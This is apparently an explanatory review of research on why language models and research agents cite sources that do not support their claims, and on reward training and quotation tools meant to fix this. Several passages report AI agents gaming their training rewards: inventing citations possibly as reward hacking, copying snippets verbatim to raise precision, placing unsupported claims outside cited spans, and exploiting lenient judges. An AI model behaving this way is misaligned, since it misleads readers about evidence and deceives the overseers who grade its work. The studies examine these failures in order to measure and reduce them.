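Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, measured activity inside two Llama models that wrote long reports from up to 15 documents. At the token for the citation number, the feed-forward blocks, which apply much of a model's stored knowledge, tended to make larger changes when the citation was correct. The researchers suggest that the model uses its stored knowledge to confirm what it reads. If post-rationalization were the main cause of bad citations, one might expect heavy use of stored knowledge to coincide with bad citations instead.

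A language model judged that the cited document did not support the claim for 107 of the larger model's 572 citations (19%) and 93 of the smaller model's 301 (31%). The study compares good and bad citations without changing anything inside the models, so larger feed-forward changes may accompany easy claims rather than cause good citations. These changes also do not show that the model used the cited document. A model can write a claim from memory and then find a document that supports it (post-rationalization), and the study would count that citation as a success.

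### Order, layout and chance

When several passages support a claim, a language model's choice between them can depend on factors unrelated to support. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, gave six language models pairs of documents in 252,000 trials. Topical relevance and position in the list had the most influence on which document the model cited first. The researchers work for Sprinklr, a software company, and wanted to help website owners get more citations.

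The effect of a source's position varies between models. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) showed small models from ChatGPT and Gemini the same eight sources in different orders. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when that source came first and 43% when it came last. For Gemini's model, position made no clear difference.

Search engines also place better pages higher, which can make position look more important than it is. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, found that GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the pages it first saw at rank 1 and 42.8% of those at rank 5. They then selected pairs of pages that supported the same fact, swapped each pair's order and had the model rewrite only its final answer. Placing a page above the other raised its citation rate by 7.9 percentage points, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and there was no gain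 in a separate set of 56 pairs.

Layout had a clearer effect. Pages rewritten with headings and lists received an average of 0.5 more citations per answer than the same content rewritten as plain paragraphs. Even with an identical input, whether the model cited a given page changed in 15% of cases when it answered again, so a test with one answer per question can give misleading results for individual citations.

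When both pages contain the fact, choosing between them by topic, order or layout doesn't reduce support, but these same factors can lead the model to cite a page that lacks the fact. Topic was hard to separate from support even when checking these pairs. An automated judge had accepted all 113 pairs as supporting the same fact, but a human reviewer rejected ten, mostly because the passages were related without asserting the same thing.

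### Right answers with incomplete citations

CITECONTROL, the benchmark that Buchmann and Gurevych built to avoid relying on a judge, measures citation mistakes separately from mistakes in the answer. Every question comes with about 20 documents, and the researchers know in advance which ones are needed. Two of its datasets need one document per question:

- RepliQA, in which the document states the answer word for word.
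- BoolQ-M, whose answers are "yes" or "no". Invented names replace the real ones, so that models cannot rely on memory.

The other two usually need more:

- MuSiQue, whose questions require a chain of two to four facts.
- NeoQA, which asks about invented news events. Some questions need a chain of two facts, and others ask for the time between two events.

The score is the average share of the needed documents that the model cites, counting only questions it answered correctly. If a question needs *n* documents, only the first *n* + 1 citations count, so a model cannot get full marks by citing everything.

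| Model or retriever | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4% | 44.6% | 14.1% | 8.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6% | 99.3% | 54.3% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8% | 99.9% | 76.1% | 81.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 99.6% | 100% | 74.2% | 91.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 87.0% | 93.8% |
| BM25 (retriever) | 98.5% | 68.3% | 48.7% | 70.8% |
| Dragon (retriever) | 99.4% | 100% | 70.4% | 68.0% |

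All tested models with at least 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) scored above 95% on both single-document datasets. So even fairly small models can usually cite the right document out of 20 if it contains everything needed. All 18 models did worse on MuSiQue and NeoQA, including GPT-5.2, the best of them. GPT-5.2's score of 87.0% on MuSiQue is an average over documents. If the model left out half of the evidence whenever its citations were incomplete, about 26% of its correct answers would have incomplete citations.

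Qwen3-32B scores 76.1% on MuSiQue when only correct answers are counted, but 62.5% when all answers are, because a model that gets the answer wrong often also misses the documents it needed.

When an answer depended on a chain of documents, models most often cited the one that contained the answer and more often missed the earlier ones. Suppose a question asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004, and another identifies Kinshasa as the capital. If the model cites only the report of the coup, the citation is on topic but supports the answer only partially, because the reader still has to know that Kinshasa is the capital.

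A model seems more likely to cite a document that states the answer. On NeoQA, most models did better when they had to calculate the time between two events from two articles, neither of which contained the answer, than when one article stated it. This fits with the planting tests, in which a few matching words were enough to move a citation. But matching words can't fully explain which document a model cites, because most models were almost perfect on BoolQ-M, where the word "yes" or "no" does little to identify the right document.

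The two retrievers, BM25 and Dragon (a dense retriever), searched the same documents using the question and the correct answer as the query. Dragon beat 13 of the 18 language models on MuSiQue. The retrievers had an advantage because they always return as many documents as the score can count, while the models often cite too few. But they were also scored on every question, which is harder than being scored only on questions answered correctly, as each model was. BM25 did badly on BoolQ-M, where adding "yes" or "no" to the query gives it little to match.

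Retrievers and language models have different strengths, so Buchmann and Gurevych combine them in a method called CITENTION. Retrievers did relatively well on documents early in a chain because the query included the question, which often names something in those documents.

The benchmark gives another reason to doubt that memory is the main problem. On MuSiQue, a model's citations were more complete for questions it could answer without any documents than for those it could not. On the single-document datasets, prior exposure helped some models and hurt others. These scores measure correct citations, so a model could still have answered from memory and found the right documents afterwards.

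### Wrong passage or unsupported claim

A better citation can fix some of these failures, but not those where no available passage supports the claim. *CiteFix* (2025) found that in one commercial system, about 80% of unverifiable facts needed only a better citation, because the model had taken the fact from one document and cited another.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) separated hallucinations from citation mistakes in three open-source deep research systems. In these systems, some agents search and take notes, and an orchestrator agent assembles the report. A language model traced the error in each faulty sentence to the agent that introduced it. The researchers counted the error as a hallucination if that agent's input did not fully support the sentence. Otherwise they counted it as a citation mistake, meaning the agent had used uncited material, cited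 nothing, or left out a source it needed.

| System | Sentences with full citation support | Errors that were hallucinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-Q | 58.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 95% |

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, most errors were citation mistakes. TrajectoryKit runs on a much smaller model, and most of its errors were claims that went beyond its material. Its orchestrator repeatedly attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that did not contain it. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model's ability matters more than the system's design, but they did not run the same system with different models.

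Besides citations that match the topic but do not support the claim, the mistakes include sentences with no citation and, in MS-Agent, citations that point to an agent's internal notes instead of a source. The method also makes errors, and its verdict matched the human one on 76% of 50 sentences from AI-Q. The main results cover only 20 research tasks.

The study also suggests that agents can lose the link between claim and source when they summarize several documents together. Agents that summarized or quoted one document at a time made mistakes in 1–15% of their sentences or excerpts. AI-Q, which summarized all the documents returned for a search together, made mistakes in 62%. Mixing up sources could be one reason why Hirsch and colleagues and others find poor citations in long reports, and why support fell as agents searched more.

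The researchers tested this on 50 tasks by giving AI-Q's orchestrator excerpts from single pages instead of notes that combined several pages. Citation precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%, while report quality barely changed. The standard errors were 2–4 points, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

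## Whether training on rewards for support reduces the failure

Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further on judgments of its answers. If the people or models judging the answers rarely open the links, the model gets no more reward for citing a page that contains the claim than for citing one that only looks right.

### What people's preferences reward

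In preference training, people compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they like better. Developers often train a reward model to predict these choices, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores higher.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected choices of this kind on a website where users put their own questions to two anonymous models with web search. Between March and May 2025, users cast 12,652 votes on 13 models. For about 800 conversations, a language model compared each claim with the page cited for it and labeled the page supporting, irrelevant or contradicting.

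To see which features went with winning, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates the probability that answer A beats answer B:

*P*(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*_A − *s*_B + Σ *β*ₖ*z*ₖ)))

Here *s* is the overall strength of the model that wrote each answer, *z*ₖ is the normalized difference between the two answers in feature *k*, and *β*ₖ is the weight of that feature. The weight was 0.29 for the number of supporting citations and 0.27 for the number of irrelevant ones. If two answers come from equally strong models and differ only by one unit in supporting citations, the answer with more of them wins 57.2% of the time. For irrelevant citations the figure is 56.7%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

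Many of the "irrelevant" citations were on topic. Among them, Miroyan and colleagues found tangentially related pages, invented connections, and claims that went slightly beyond the page's content.

The analysis is correlational, and length could explain part of both weights, because users preferred longer answers (a weight of 0.33) and longer answers have room for more citations of every kind. The study also measured what users like, and nobody trained a model on the votes. Still, votes like these would give a reward model almost no signal for distinguishing supporting citations from unsupporting ones.

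Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked for signs that training has already had such an effect. Reward hacking means earning a high reward while doing worse at what the reward was supposed to measure. The pre-registered study is mainly about fabricated references, but its count of bad citations also includes real works cited for claims they don't support. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, medicine and science to 12 versions of three open models, from base versions trained only to predict text to fully trained ones.

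When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated share of answers with a bad citation rose from 34% to 74% in the versions with further training and fell from 9% to 1% in the base versions. Answer length doesn't seem to be the cause of the rise, because a prompt that asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources gave a rate 28 points lower than the citation prompt did (13 points in the analysis as first registered). The base versions' low rates are weak evidence that they cite better, since they cited anything in only 5–21% of their answers.

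Naboulsi also trained a simple preference model on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works exist. It preferred the output of the further-trained versions 86% of the time, and it rewarded the number of citations. Naboulsi answers the question in the study's title with "possibly, but not proven". Models with more training also follow instructions better, so they may instead invent sources because someone asked for them. Testing whether the reward is the cause would require changing it during training.

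### Putting support into the reward

Researchers have been changing the reward for several years, mostly to improve citations rather than to explain them. GopherCite, published by DeepMind in 2022, learned from human preferences to back its answers with verbatim quotations, and it did better when it could decline the questions it was least sure of. In 2024, Huang and colleagues gave separate rewards for correctness, citation recall and citation precision, and Trust-Align trained models on pairs of better and worse answers, including cases where the right response was to refuse. SelfCite, from 2025, rewards a citation if removing the cited sentences makes the model's answer less probable and keeping only those sentences does not, so it doesn't need a judge of support.

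Newer work applies rewards for support to research agents. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, trained an agent of that name from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It first learned to imitate about 16,000 examples of searching and answering, mostly written by GPT-5, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning followed, on roughly 9,000 questions. (Some of these came from Search Arena, but the votes played no part.) The main reward was a rubric, a list of criteria specific to each question, which a language model graded. A separate citation reward worked as follows:

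1. Software extracts the claims in the answer and the retrieved snippets cited for each one.
2. A judge reads the claim's snippets as one text and sets recall *r* to 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. If a claim has no citation, *r* is 0 when the judge thinks it needs one and 1 when it doesn't.
3. The judge sets precision *p* to 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they are not. A claim without a citation gets 1.
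4. Each claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two, F1 = 2*rp* / (*r* + *p*), or 0 if both are 0.

The reward for the whole answer is then:

citation reward = 0.6 × (average F1) + 0.4 × (share of citations that resolve)

A citation resolves if its identifier belongs to a snippet the agent retrieved. This part of the formula penalizes invented identifiers but does not measure whether the snippet supports the claim.

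The table works out the reward for answers in which every claim is of the same kind and every citation resolves.

| Claims in the answer | *r* | *p* | F1 | Citation reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully supported | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Partly supported | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| Cited, with no support | 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Uncited, citation needed | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncited, no citation needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

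Giving 0.4 to an answer whose citations support nothing matters less than it seems, because the training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and rewards each one relative to the group's average. If every answer in the group gets the same 0.4 for resolving its citations, that amount cancels out.

Moving from no support to partial support raises F1 by 0.4, while moving from partial to full support raises it by only 0.2. For example, the earlier claim that telvarine, the invented blood pressure drug, lowers blood pressure in adults of every age cites a trial in people aged 40 to 65. If the judge calls this partial support, the claim gets two thirds of the available F1. Narrowing the claim to the trial's age group would add the remaining third. The reward therefore encourages fixing an overstatement, but less strongly than it encourages finding some related evidence.

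In a longer answer with other good citations, the formula also gives a claim an F1 of 0 whether its citation is missing or fails to support it. An unsupporting citation is worse for the reader, because it looks like evidence. But if there is some chance that the judge will call an on-topic snippet partial support, the agent can expect a higher reward for attaching one than for citing nothing. Because the judge reads all of a claim's snippets together, adding an irrelevant passage to a well-supported sentence doesn't change its score, whereas the benchmark ALCE would mark the extra citation as a failure.

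### A looser judge

*DEEPRUBRIC* adapts the same reward to another agent built from Qwen3-8B, DEEPRUBRIC-8B. It keeps the 0.6 weight on F1 but changes what the other 0.4 measures. It multiplies the share of citations that resolve by the share of cited claims long enough to be meaningful, then adjusts the result for how evenly the citations are spread and how many different sources there are, up to six. The 0.8 and 0.4 in the table are therefore upper limits for this version.

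The instructions for its judge are loose. A statement counts as fully supported if the snippet supports "most" of its information, and as partially supported if the snippet supports more than half and a small portion is missing or contradicts the snippet. For precision, the snippet need only support "some key points". A sentence that gives the telvarine trial's size, length and patients correctly but puts the fall in blood pressure at 19 mmHg instead of 9 would qualify as partially supported. A hurried judge might even rate it fully supported, because most of it is right.

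Support also accounts for only a modest part of this agent's reward. The citation reward has a weight of 0.2 in the total, the rubric has a weight of 0.5, and rewards for format and searching make up the rest. If every claim in an answer went from partial to full support, the citation reward would rise by 0.2, which would raise the total by 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. An 8-point improvement in the rubric score would add the same amount.

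### Support before and after training

Both papers tested their agents on ScholarQA-CS2, whose 100 test questions ask for summaries of scientific literature. The questions are new to the agents but of a familiar type, since both agents trained partly on scientific material.

| | DR Tulu: precision | DR Tulu: recall | DEEPRUBRIC-8B: precision | DEEPRUBRIC-8B: recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
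| Qwen3-8B with search, untrained | 53.7% | 40.3% | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| After imitation | 65.3% | 51.6% | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 71.6% | 91.5% | 72.2% |

The gains are large for this field. Reinforcement learning added 25 points of precision and 20 of recall for DR Tulu, but only 8 and 11 for DEEPRUBRIC-8B. The two models had similar rewards and similar final scores, but DEEPRUBRIC-8B started reinforcement learning from higher scores. It had already been trained to imitate just 200 examples written by GPT-5.1, which produced about 80% of its total gain in precision and two thirds of its gain in recall. Shao and colleagues found that training DR Tulu to imitate their full set of examples gave slightly lower citation scores than using a smaller set, so part of its later improvement may be recovery of that loss.

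The 25-point gain in precision from the reward is therefore specific to DR Tulu's starting point. A few hundred well-cited examples might have produced much of the same gain.

With final recall at about 72%, more than a quarter of the statements also still lack full support or have no citation. Even with precision above 90%, statements could still often overstate their sources, because ScholarQA-CS2, like the training reward, counts partial support as a success.

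### What the citation reward itself added

Reinforcement learning in these studies rewarded several things at once, so the before-and-after scores don't show what the citation reward contributed. Shao and colleagues partly tested this. After 650 training steps, they split the run into two branches, removed the citation reward from one, and trained both for another 650 steps. The overall ScholarQA-CS2 score was 86.4 with the reward and 86.7 without it. They conclude that the rubrics drive the gains.

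This doesn't follow for citations. Both branches had already trained for 650 steps on the citation reward, which the researchers found had converged by then. The experiment therefore shows that the agent could do without further citation reward, at least for a while, but not that it would have learned to cite without any. The overall score also averages four parts, only two of which concern citations, so better coverage of the topic could hide a fall of several points in citation recall.

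In the main training run, the researchers switched the citation reward off after step 650, partly to save time, and switched it on again at step 3,350 because citation performance had dropped. The first and last rows below come from Shao and colleagues, and the middle two come from *DEEPRUBRIC*, which lists earlier versions of DR Tulu for comparison. Coverage is the share of rubric points that the answers earned.

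| Training step | Citation reward | Coverage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Not yet in use | 81.4% | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| 1,000 | Off since step 650 | 84.8% | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| 1,900 | Still off | 89.6% | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| About 4,000 | On again since step 3,350 | 92.4% | 90.5% | 71.6% |

Nearly all of the improvement in citations came in the first 1,000 steps, when the citation reward was on for most of the time. After that, coverage kept rising while recall fell by 4.5 points, most likely because an answer with more content has more claims to support. Recall did not return to its peak when the citation reward was turned back on for the last 650 steps. Small differences in these scores mean little, since the two papers report overall scores of 85.8 and 86.7 for what appears to be the same 1,000-step version.

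The experiments in *DEEPRUBRIC* can't show whether rewarding support reduces the failure, because they vary how the rubrics are made but keep the citation reward the same. The cleanest test would be to train a model with no citation reward from the first step and score precision and recall separately.

### Rewarding a chain of evidence

A different approach comes closer to such a comparison. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, work on questions that need several facts, where models often cite the document with the answer and leave out the ones that lead to it. Their method, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), uses a language model to break each training question into single facts with the unknown names left blank. A fact counts only if it passes three tests:

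1. The response gives the names that fill the blanks.
2. The pages cited in the response fully support the completed fact.
3. The fact connects to the final answer, directly or through other supported facts.

The earlier question about a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo has two such facts: some city is the capital, and a coup took place in that city on some date. Suppose a response names Kinshasa and 28 March 2004 but cites only the news report of the coup. Only the second fact is supported, so the evidence score is 1/2. If the response instead cites only a page about Kinshasa being the capital, the score is 0 because, although that fact is supported, no supported fact connects it to the date.

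The evidence score then joins an ordinary reward for the right answer:

reward = 0.7 × (answer correct) + 0.3 × (answer correct) × (evidence score ÷ best evidence score in the group)

A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, however well the agent cites it. If another response in the group has complete evidence, the response that cites only the news report gets 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and a correct response with no valid evidence gets 0.7.

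Zhang and colleagues ran a controlled comparison, which the other two studies lack. They trained the same 30-billion-parameter model twice, once with this reward and once with the reward for correct answers alone. They then counted facts on BrowseComp questions that all the agents had solved.

| Average per question | Before reinforcement learning | Answer-only reward | With evidence reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
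| Facts in the question | 10.1 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Facts with every name given | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Of these, supported by cited pages | 6.2 | 5.3 | 6.6 |
| Of these, connected to the answer | 4.5 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Pages cited | 3.8 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

Dividing the third row by the second gives the share of stated facts that the cited pages supported. It was 78% before reinforcement learning, 71% after training on answers alone, and 80% with the evidence reward. The evidence reward did considerably better than training on answers alone but hardly changed the share from its level before reinforcement learning. Its main effect may therefore have been to prevent the drop seen with answer-only training. Khan and Bhuyan found no reliable effect of answer-only rewards, but they measured how easily planted words moved a citation, not whether the cited page supported the claim.

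The results in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error for them, and the test applies the same criteria as the training reward. The test also checks each fact against all the cited pages together, up to 20 of them, so citing more pages makes it easier to pass, and the agent with the evidence reward did cite more. The method should reduce missing evidence, but it doesn't directly reward the agent for attaching each page to the right sentence.

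### Copying the source

A higher support score can come from better citing or from less useful changes. The most obvious of these is copying, since copied sentences earned almost perfect citation scores under ALCE.

The training setup may encourage models to copy their sources. *DEEPRUBRIC* adds to its judge's description of full support that the statement and parts of the snippet "are almost identical". A faithful paraphrase should pass too, but a judge that takes this wording literally will prefer a copy. One of the examples that DR Tulu learned to imitate contains a 40-word cited passage that copies a snippet word for word, except for an omitted abbreviation and a closing phrase about dates.

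Shao and colleagues knew of the risk. Their rubrics change during training, and a language model can add criteria that penalize bad behavior it detects in the agent's answers. They give copying to raise citation precision as an example of such behavior, but they don't report how much copying there was before or after, so its share of the gain is unknown. Comparing the wording of cited passages with their snippets at each stage would be an easy way to find out.

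### Easier claims

An agent can also raise its average by dropping claims it can't support. With seven fully supported claims and three unsupported ones, the average F1 is 0.7 and DR Tulu's citation reward is 0.82. Dropping the three unsupported claims raises the reward to 1.0. Deleting an unsupported claim is often the right correction for a reader too, unless the reader asked about it.

DR Tulu's coverage on ScholarQA-CS2 rose from 81% to 92% during reinforcement learning, so it didn't improve by saying less about the subject. DEEPRUBRIC-8B's coverage rose from 78% to 86%. The agent with the evidence reward also named slightly more facts than before, while the answer-only agent named fewer.

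Coverage doesn't prevent an agent from making an ambitious claim outside the citation and an easier one inside it. DR Tulu marks the exact words that each citation covers, and an example answer in the paper shows this problem. Asked how a particular mutation causes disease, the agent wrote that the mutation fits a mechanism that makes neurons too excitable. The citation that follows covers only the statement that ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, classifies the mutation. A judge would probably pass the cited words, but a reader will take the link as evidence for the mechanism.

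The reward partly protects against this, because the judge can decide that the plain text needed a citation. It is hard to know whether the judge does so reliably. The example shows that the behavior survived training, but one answer isn't enough to tell how common it is.

### Refusing more often

An agent that declines difficult questions will have fewer bad citations. By the formula above, an answer that makes no factual claims and cites nothing gets a citation reward of 0.6, compared with 0.4 for an answer whose citations support none of its claims and 0.8 for one with partial support. If only the citation reward counted, an agent with poor evidence might do best by saying that it found nothing.

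The other rewards strongly discourage refusal. A refusal meets few of the rubric's criteria, and under CaRR it earns zero. The rise in coverage also makes widespread refusal an unlikely explanation for the gains. These rewards may even discourage refusal too much. Unlike Trust-Align, none of them includes a term for correctly recognizing that the evidence is missing, so an agent that has found only related material has a strong incentive to write an answer and cite that material.

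### Exploiting the judge

The judge that gives the reward makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning tends to exploit them. The judges examined earlier often accepted sources that were on the same topic as the claim but did not support it. An agent trained against such a judge could learn to cite sources the judge accepts, whether or not they support the claim.

DR Tulu's training judge was GPT-4.1-mini, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the test. Tricks that raise scores only with GPT-4.1-mini should fail with Gemini, so the gain probably doesn't come only from exploiting one judge. A shorter run used Qwen3-8B, the model DR Tulu started from, both as the judge and to write the rubrics. The overall score still rose from 72.3 to 85.3. Even perfect marks on the two parts unrelated to citations could account for only 6.9 of those 13 points, so training with this weak judge must have improved the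 citation scores as well.

A different evaluator doesn't protect against errors that both judges share, and language models from different companies may well be lenient about the same kinds of overstatement. Recall is the better measure here because it requires full support in the test. It rose by 20 points for DR Tulu and 11 for DEEPRUBRIC-8B.

A higher total reward may not mean better test performance. Shao and colleagues also trained a version without the imitation stage, which reached a higher training reward than the normal version but did much worse on the tests. They suggest that it may have learned to satisfy the preferences of GPT-4.1-mini. This result concerns the total reward, of which citations are one part.

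Another of their tests scores support on 47 questions about genetic mutations. When only a source's title is available, the judge is instructed to count the source as supporting if the title suggests that it is relevant. For such sources the test measures topical relevance, so a good score is weak evidence that on-topic failures have become rarer.

Zhang and colleagues compared their judge with human labels, and it agreed with them on 95.1% of 164 facts. The facts came from ten responses that the model wrote before reinforcement learning. If training led the agent to produce output that the judge wrongly accepted, this check would not have detected it. Having a person compare citations from before and after training, without knowing which were which, would give far better evidence, even with only a few hundred examples.

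All three papers also test their agents on DeepResearch Bench, but they give only its scores for report quality and omit its independent, automated score for citation accuracy.

### Costs in coverage and usefulness

The split run with DR Tulu gives the most direct estimate of what the citation reward costs.

| Benchmark | Citation reward kept | Citation reward removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 42.7 | 44.7 |
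| ResearchQA (academic questions) | 71.0 | 71.9 |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 42.1 | 41.4 |
| Average | 60.6 | 61.2 |

Scores were 2 points lower on the medical questions with the reward than without it, and slightly less than 1 point higher on research reports. With one run of each kind, differences this small could easily be chance. The clearer drawback is that the judge has to check every claim in every answer, which Shao and colleagues report slowed training dramatically.

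In CaRR, the weight on evidence greatly affects how often the agent finds the right answer. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller, 4-billion-parameter model with several values of this weight.

| Weight on evidence | BrowseComp | GAIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (answer only) | 14.7% | 41.1% |
| 0.1 | 13.0% | 46.3% |
| 0.3 | 17.5% | 50.2% |
| 0.5 | 17.0% | 42.4% |

Giving the evidence reward a weight of 0.3 improved accuracy on both tests. One explanation is that an agent can't skip steps it has to document. Over the course of training, agents with the evidence reward searched more, while those with the answer-only reward searched less and tended to stop once the last few clues fitted. At a weight of 0.5, most of the benefit on GAIA was gone, and the researchers suspect that the extra weight distracted the agent from finding the answer.

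The reward's design matters as much as its weight. When the researchers dropped the requirement that facts connect to the answer, accuracy on BrowseComp fell from 17.5% to 15.1%, because the agent learned to collect well-cited facts that had nothing to do with the answer. When they also rewarded evidence in wrong answers, accuracy fell to 13.3%, below the result for the answer-only reward. These comparisons cover only accuracy, so we don't know how each change affected support.

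Systems can also reach these citation scores without reward training. Ai2 ScholarQA, which runs the much larger Claude Sonnet through a fixed series of steps, had a citation precision of 92.4% and a recall of 81.2% on the same benchmark, almost 10 points above DR Tulu's recall. However, it scored only 36.1 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with DR Tulu's 45.4, and cost an estimated $1.30 per question, compared with about a fifth of a cent for DR Tulu.

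## Checking and repairing citations outside training

Developers can also leave the model as it is and change the steps around it. They can have it select evidence before it writes, require an exact quotation with every claim, search for sources after the answer is written, or check each citation and correct the ones that fail. Many systems combine several of these methods.

We can try them on the earlier telvarine example. Suppose the model writes that among older adults, dizziness was no more common with telvarine than with a placebo. It cites the passage about adults aged 40 to 65, even though its input also includes the passage about patients over 70.

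### Choosing the evidence before writing

An evidence-first system reverses the usual order:

1. The model reads the retrieved documents and marks the passages it wants to use.
2. It groups them according to the sentence that each group will support.
3. It writes each sentence from its own group, and the group's sources become the citation.

Buchmann and Gurevych note that this approach enforces a strict mapping between evidence and answer, and give a 2024 method by Slobodkin and colleagues as an example. A sentence written from the passage about patients over 70 can't be linked to the other passage. The model also doesn't have to trace a fact back to its source after processing dozens of pages.

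But the model can still mark the wrong passage, overstate the right one, or add something from its training. If it marks only the passage about people aged 40 to 65 and then writes about "older adults", the citation is on topic but doesn't support the claim, even though the model followed the procedure. The approach is also slow because it needs several model calls per answer, which is why Buchmann and Gurevych left it out of their experiments.

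### Requiring an exact quotation

A quotation gives the reader much less text to check than a link to a whole page. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, tested a format called FullCite, in which a document's identifier and a word-for-word quotation follow every claim. They compared three ways of getting a model to comply:

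- Prompting: the instructions ask for exact quotations, and nothing enforces them.
- Constrained decoding: while the model writes a quotation, software blocks every token that would depart from the document's text. If the model gets stuck, it starts the answer again, up to three times.
- Closest match: the model writes freely, and software then replaces an inexact quotation with the most similar text in the cited document, if the two share enough words.

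The table gives F1 scores for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on three sets of questions. "Document" measures whether the model cited the documents listed as evidence, and "passage" measures how well its quotations matched the listed evidence in those documents. In the last row, Gemma-3-12B, another small model, wrote answers without citations, and software then searched the documents for the best sentence to attach.

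| Method | ASQA: document | ASQA: passage | BioASQ: document | BioASQ: passage | ExpertQA: document | ExpertQA: passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 33.9 | 12.8 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 56.4 | 5.6 |
| Constrained decoding | 74.6 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 17.4 | 65.8 | 27.2 |
| Closest match | 81.0 | 61.9 | 49.3 | 24.2 | 53.9 | 28.4 |
| Search after writing | 93.7 | 75.1 | 47.4 | 16.8 | 82.5 | 32.7 |

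Every method found the right document more reliably than the right passage. The ASQA scores are high partly because the task was easy, with an average of only 1.6 documents per question. On the biomedical questions in BioASQ, which came with five documents each, no method in the table scored above 25 for finding the right passage.

Enforcing quotations also made the models refuse much more often. When every attempt at a valid quotation failed, the system replied that it could not answer from the documents. This happened for 57% of ASQA questions with constrained decoding and 42% with closest match, compared with 0.2% with prompting. Yeginbergen and colleagues suggest that some documents contain no explicit evidence to quote. But they had already removed about 350 ASQA examples for that reason, so many of the refusals probably occurred because the models had trouble with the format.

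### A real quotation may not support the claim

Constrained decoding can guarantee that the quoted words are in the document, but not that they support the claim. For the earlier claim that longer sleep lowers blood pressure, a model could quote the trial report exactly ("had lower blood pressure at the end of the trial") and the claim would still be unsupported.

The closest-match method can replace a misquotation with a genuine quotation that contradicts the claim. Suppose the model claims a fall of 19 mmHg and invents the quotation "Systolic pressure fell by an average of 19 mmHg in the telvarine group". The trial report has the same 13-word sentence with 9 instead of 19. The software measures overlap as the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words across both texts, which is 12/14, or 0.86. This is above the cutoff of 0.7, so the software inserts the genuine quotation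 but leaves the false claim unchanged. A reader who compares the claim with the quotation will now see the mismatch immediately.

Yeginbergen and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic scores do not fully capture entailment. A passage score compares the quotation with the evidence listed for the question, not with the claim the model wrote.

Anthropic's Citations feature, introduced for developers in January 2025, offers the same kind of guarantee. It splits the developer's documents into sentences, Claude indicates which sentences support each part of its answer, and software copies out the cited text. Anthropic guarantees in its documentation that every citation is a valid pointer to the supplied documents. This rules out invented quotations and sources, but Claude can still choose a sentence that doesn't support the claim.

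### Searching again for each finished claim

A system can write the answer before searching, then use each finished claim as a query and attach the best result. In the telvarine example, searching for the whole sentence might find the passage about patients over 70, but a retriever may still rank the other passage higher because it contains the word "dizziness".

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared citing while writing with adding citations afterwards. Almost all the methods used the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the most closely matched comparison, in which both approaches used ordinary retrieval. Correctness combines precision and recall, measured against a reference list of citations. Coverage is the share of those citations that appear in the response.

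| Dataset | Correctness: while writing | Correctness: afterwards | Coverage: while writing | Coverage: afterwards | Seconds: while writing | Seconds: afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALCE | 31.9% | 34.0% | 34.0% | 62.0% | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| LongBench-Cite | 16.7% | 9.3% | 57.7% | 78.0% | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 28.2% | 27.2% | 80.2% | 81.4% | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| FEVER (fact checking) | 76.9% | 67.1% | 70.2% | 75.4% | 3.0 | 2.8 |

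Adding citations after drafting raised coverage on all four datasets and lowered correctness on three, though the differences on REASONS are tiny. Among more elaborate methods, the tradeoff was clearest on FEVER, where a method that reasons step by step about its citations while writing reached 94% correctness but only 27% coverage. CEG, which searches after drafting and then attaches and verifies citations, reached 77% correctness and 74% coverage. CEG was also faster on every dataset, taking 2–10 seconds per question compared with 3–17 for the step-by-step method.

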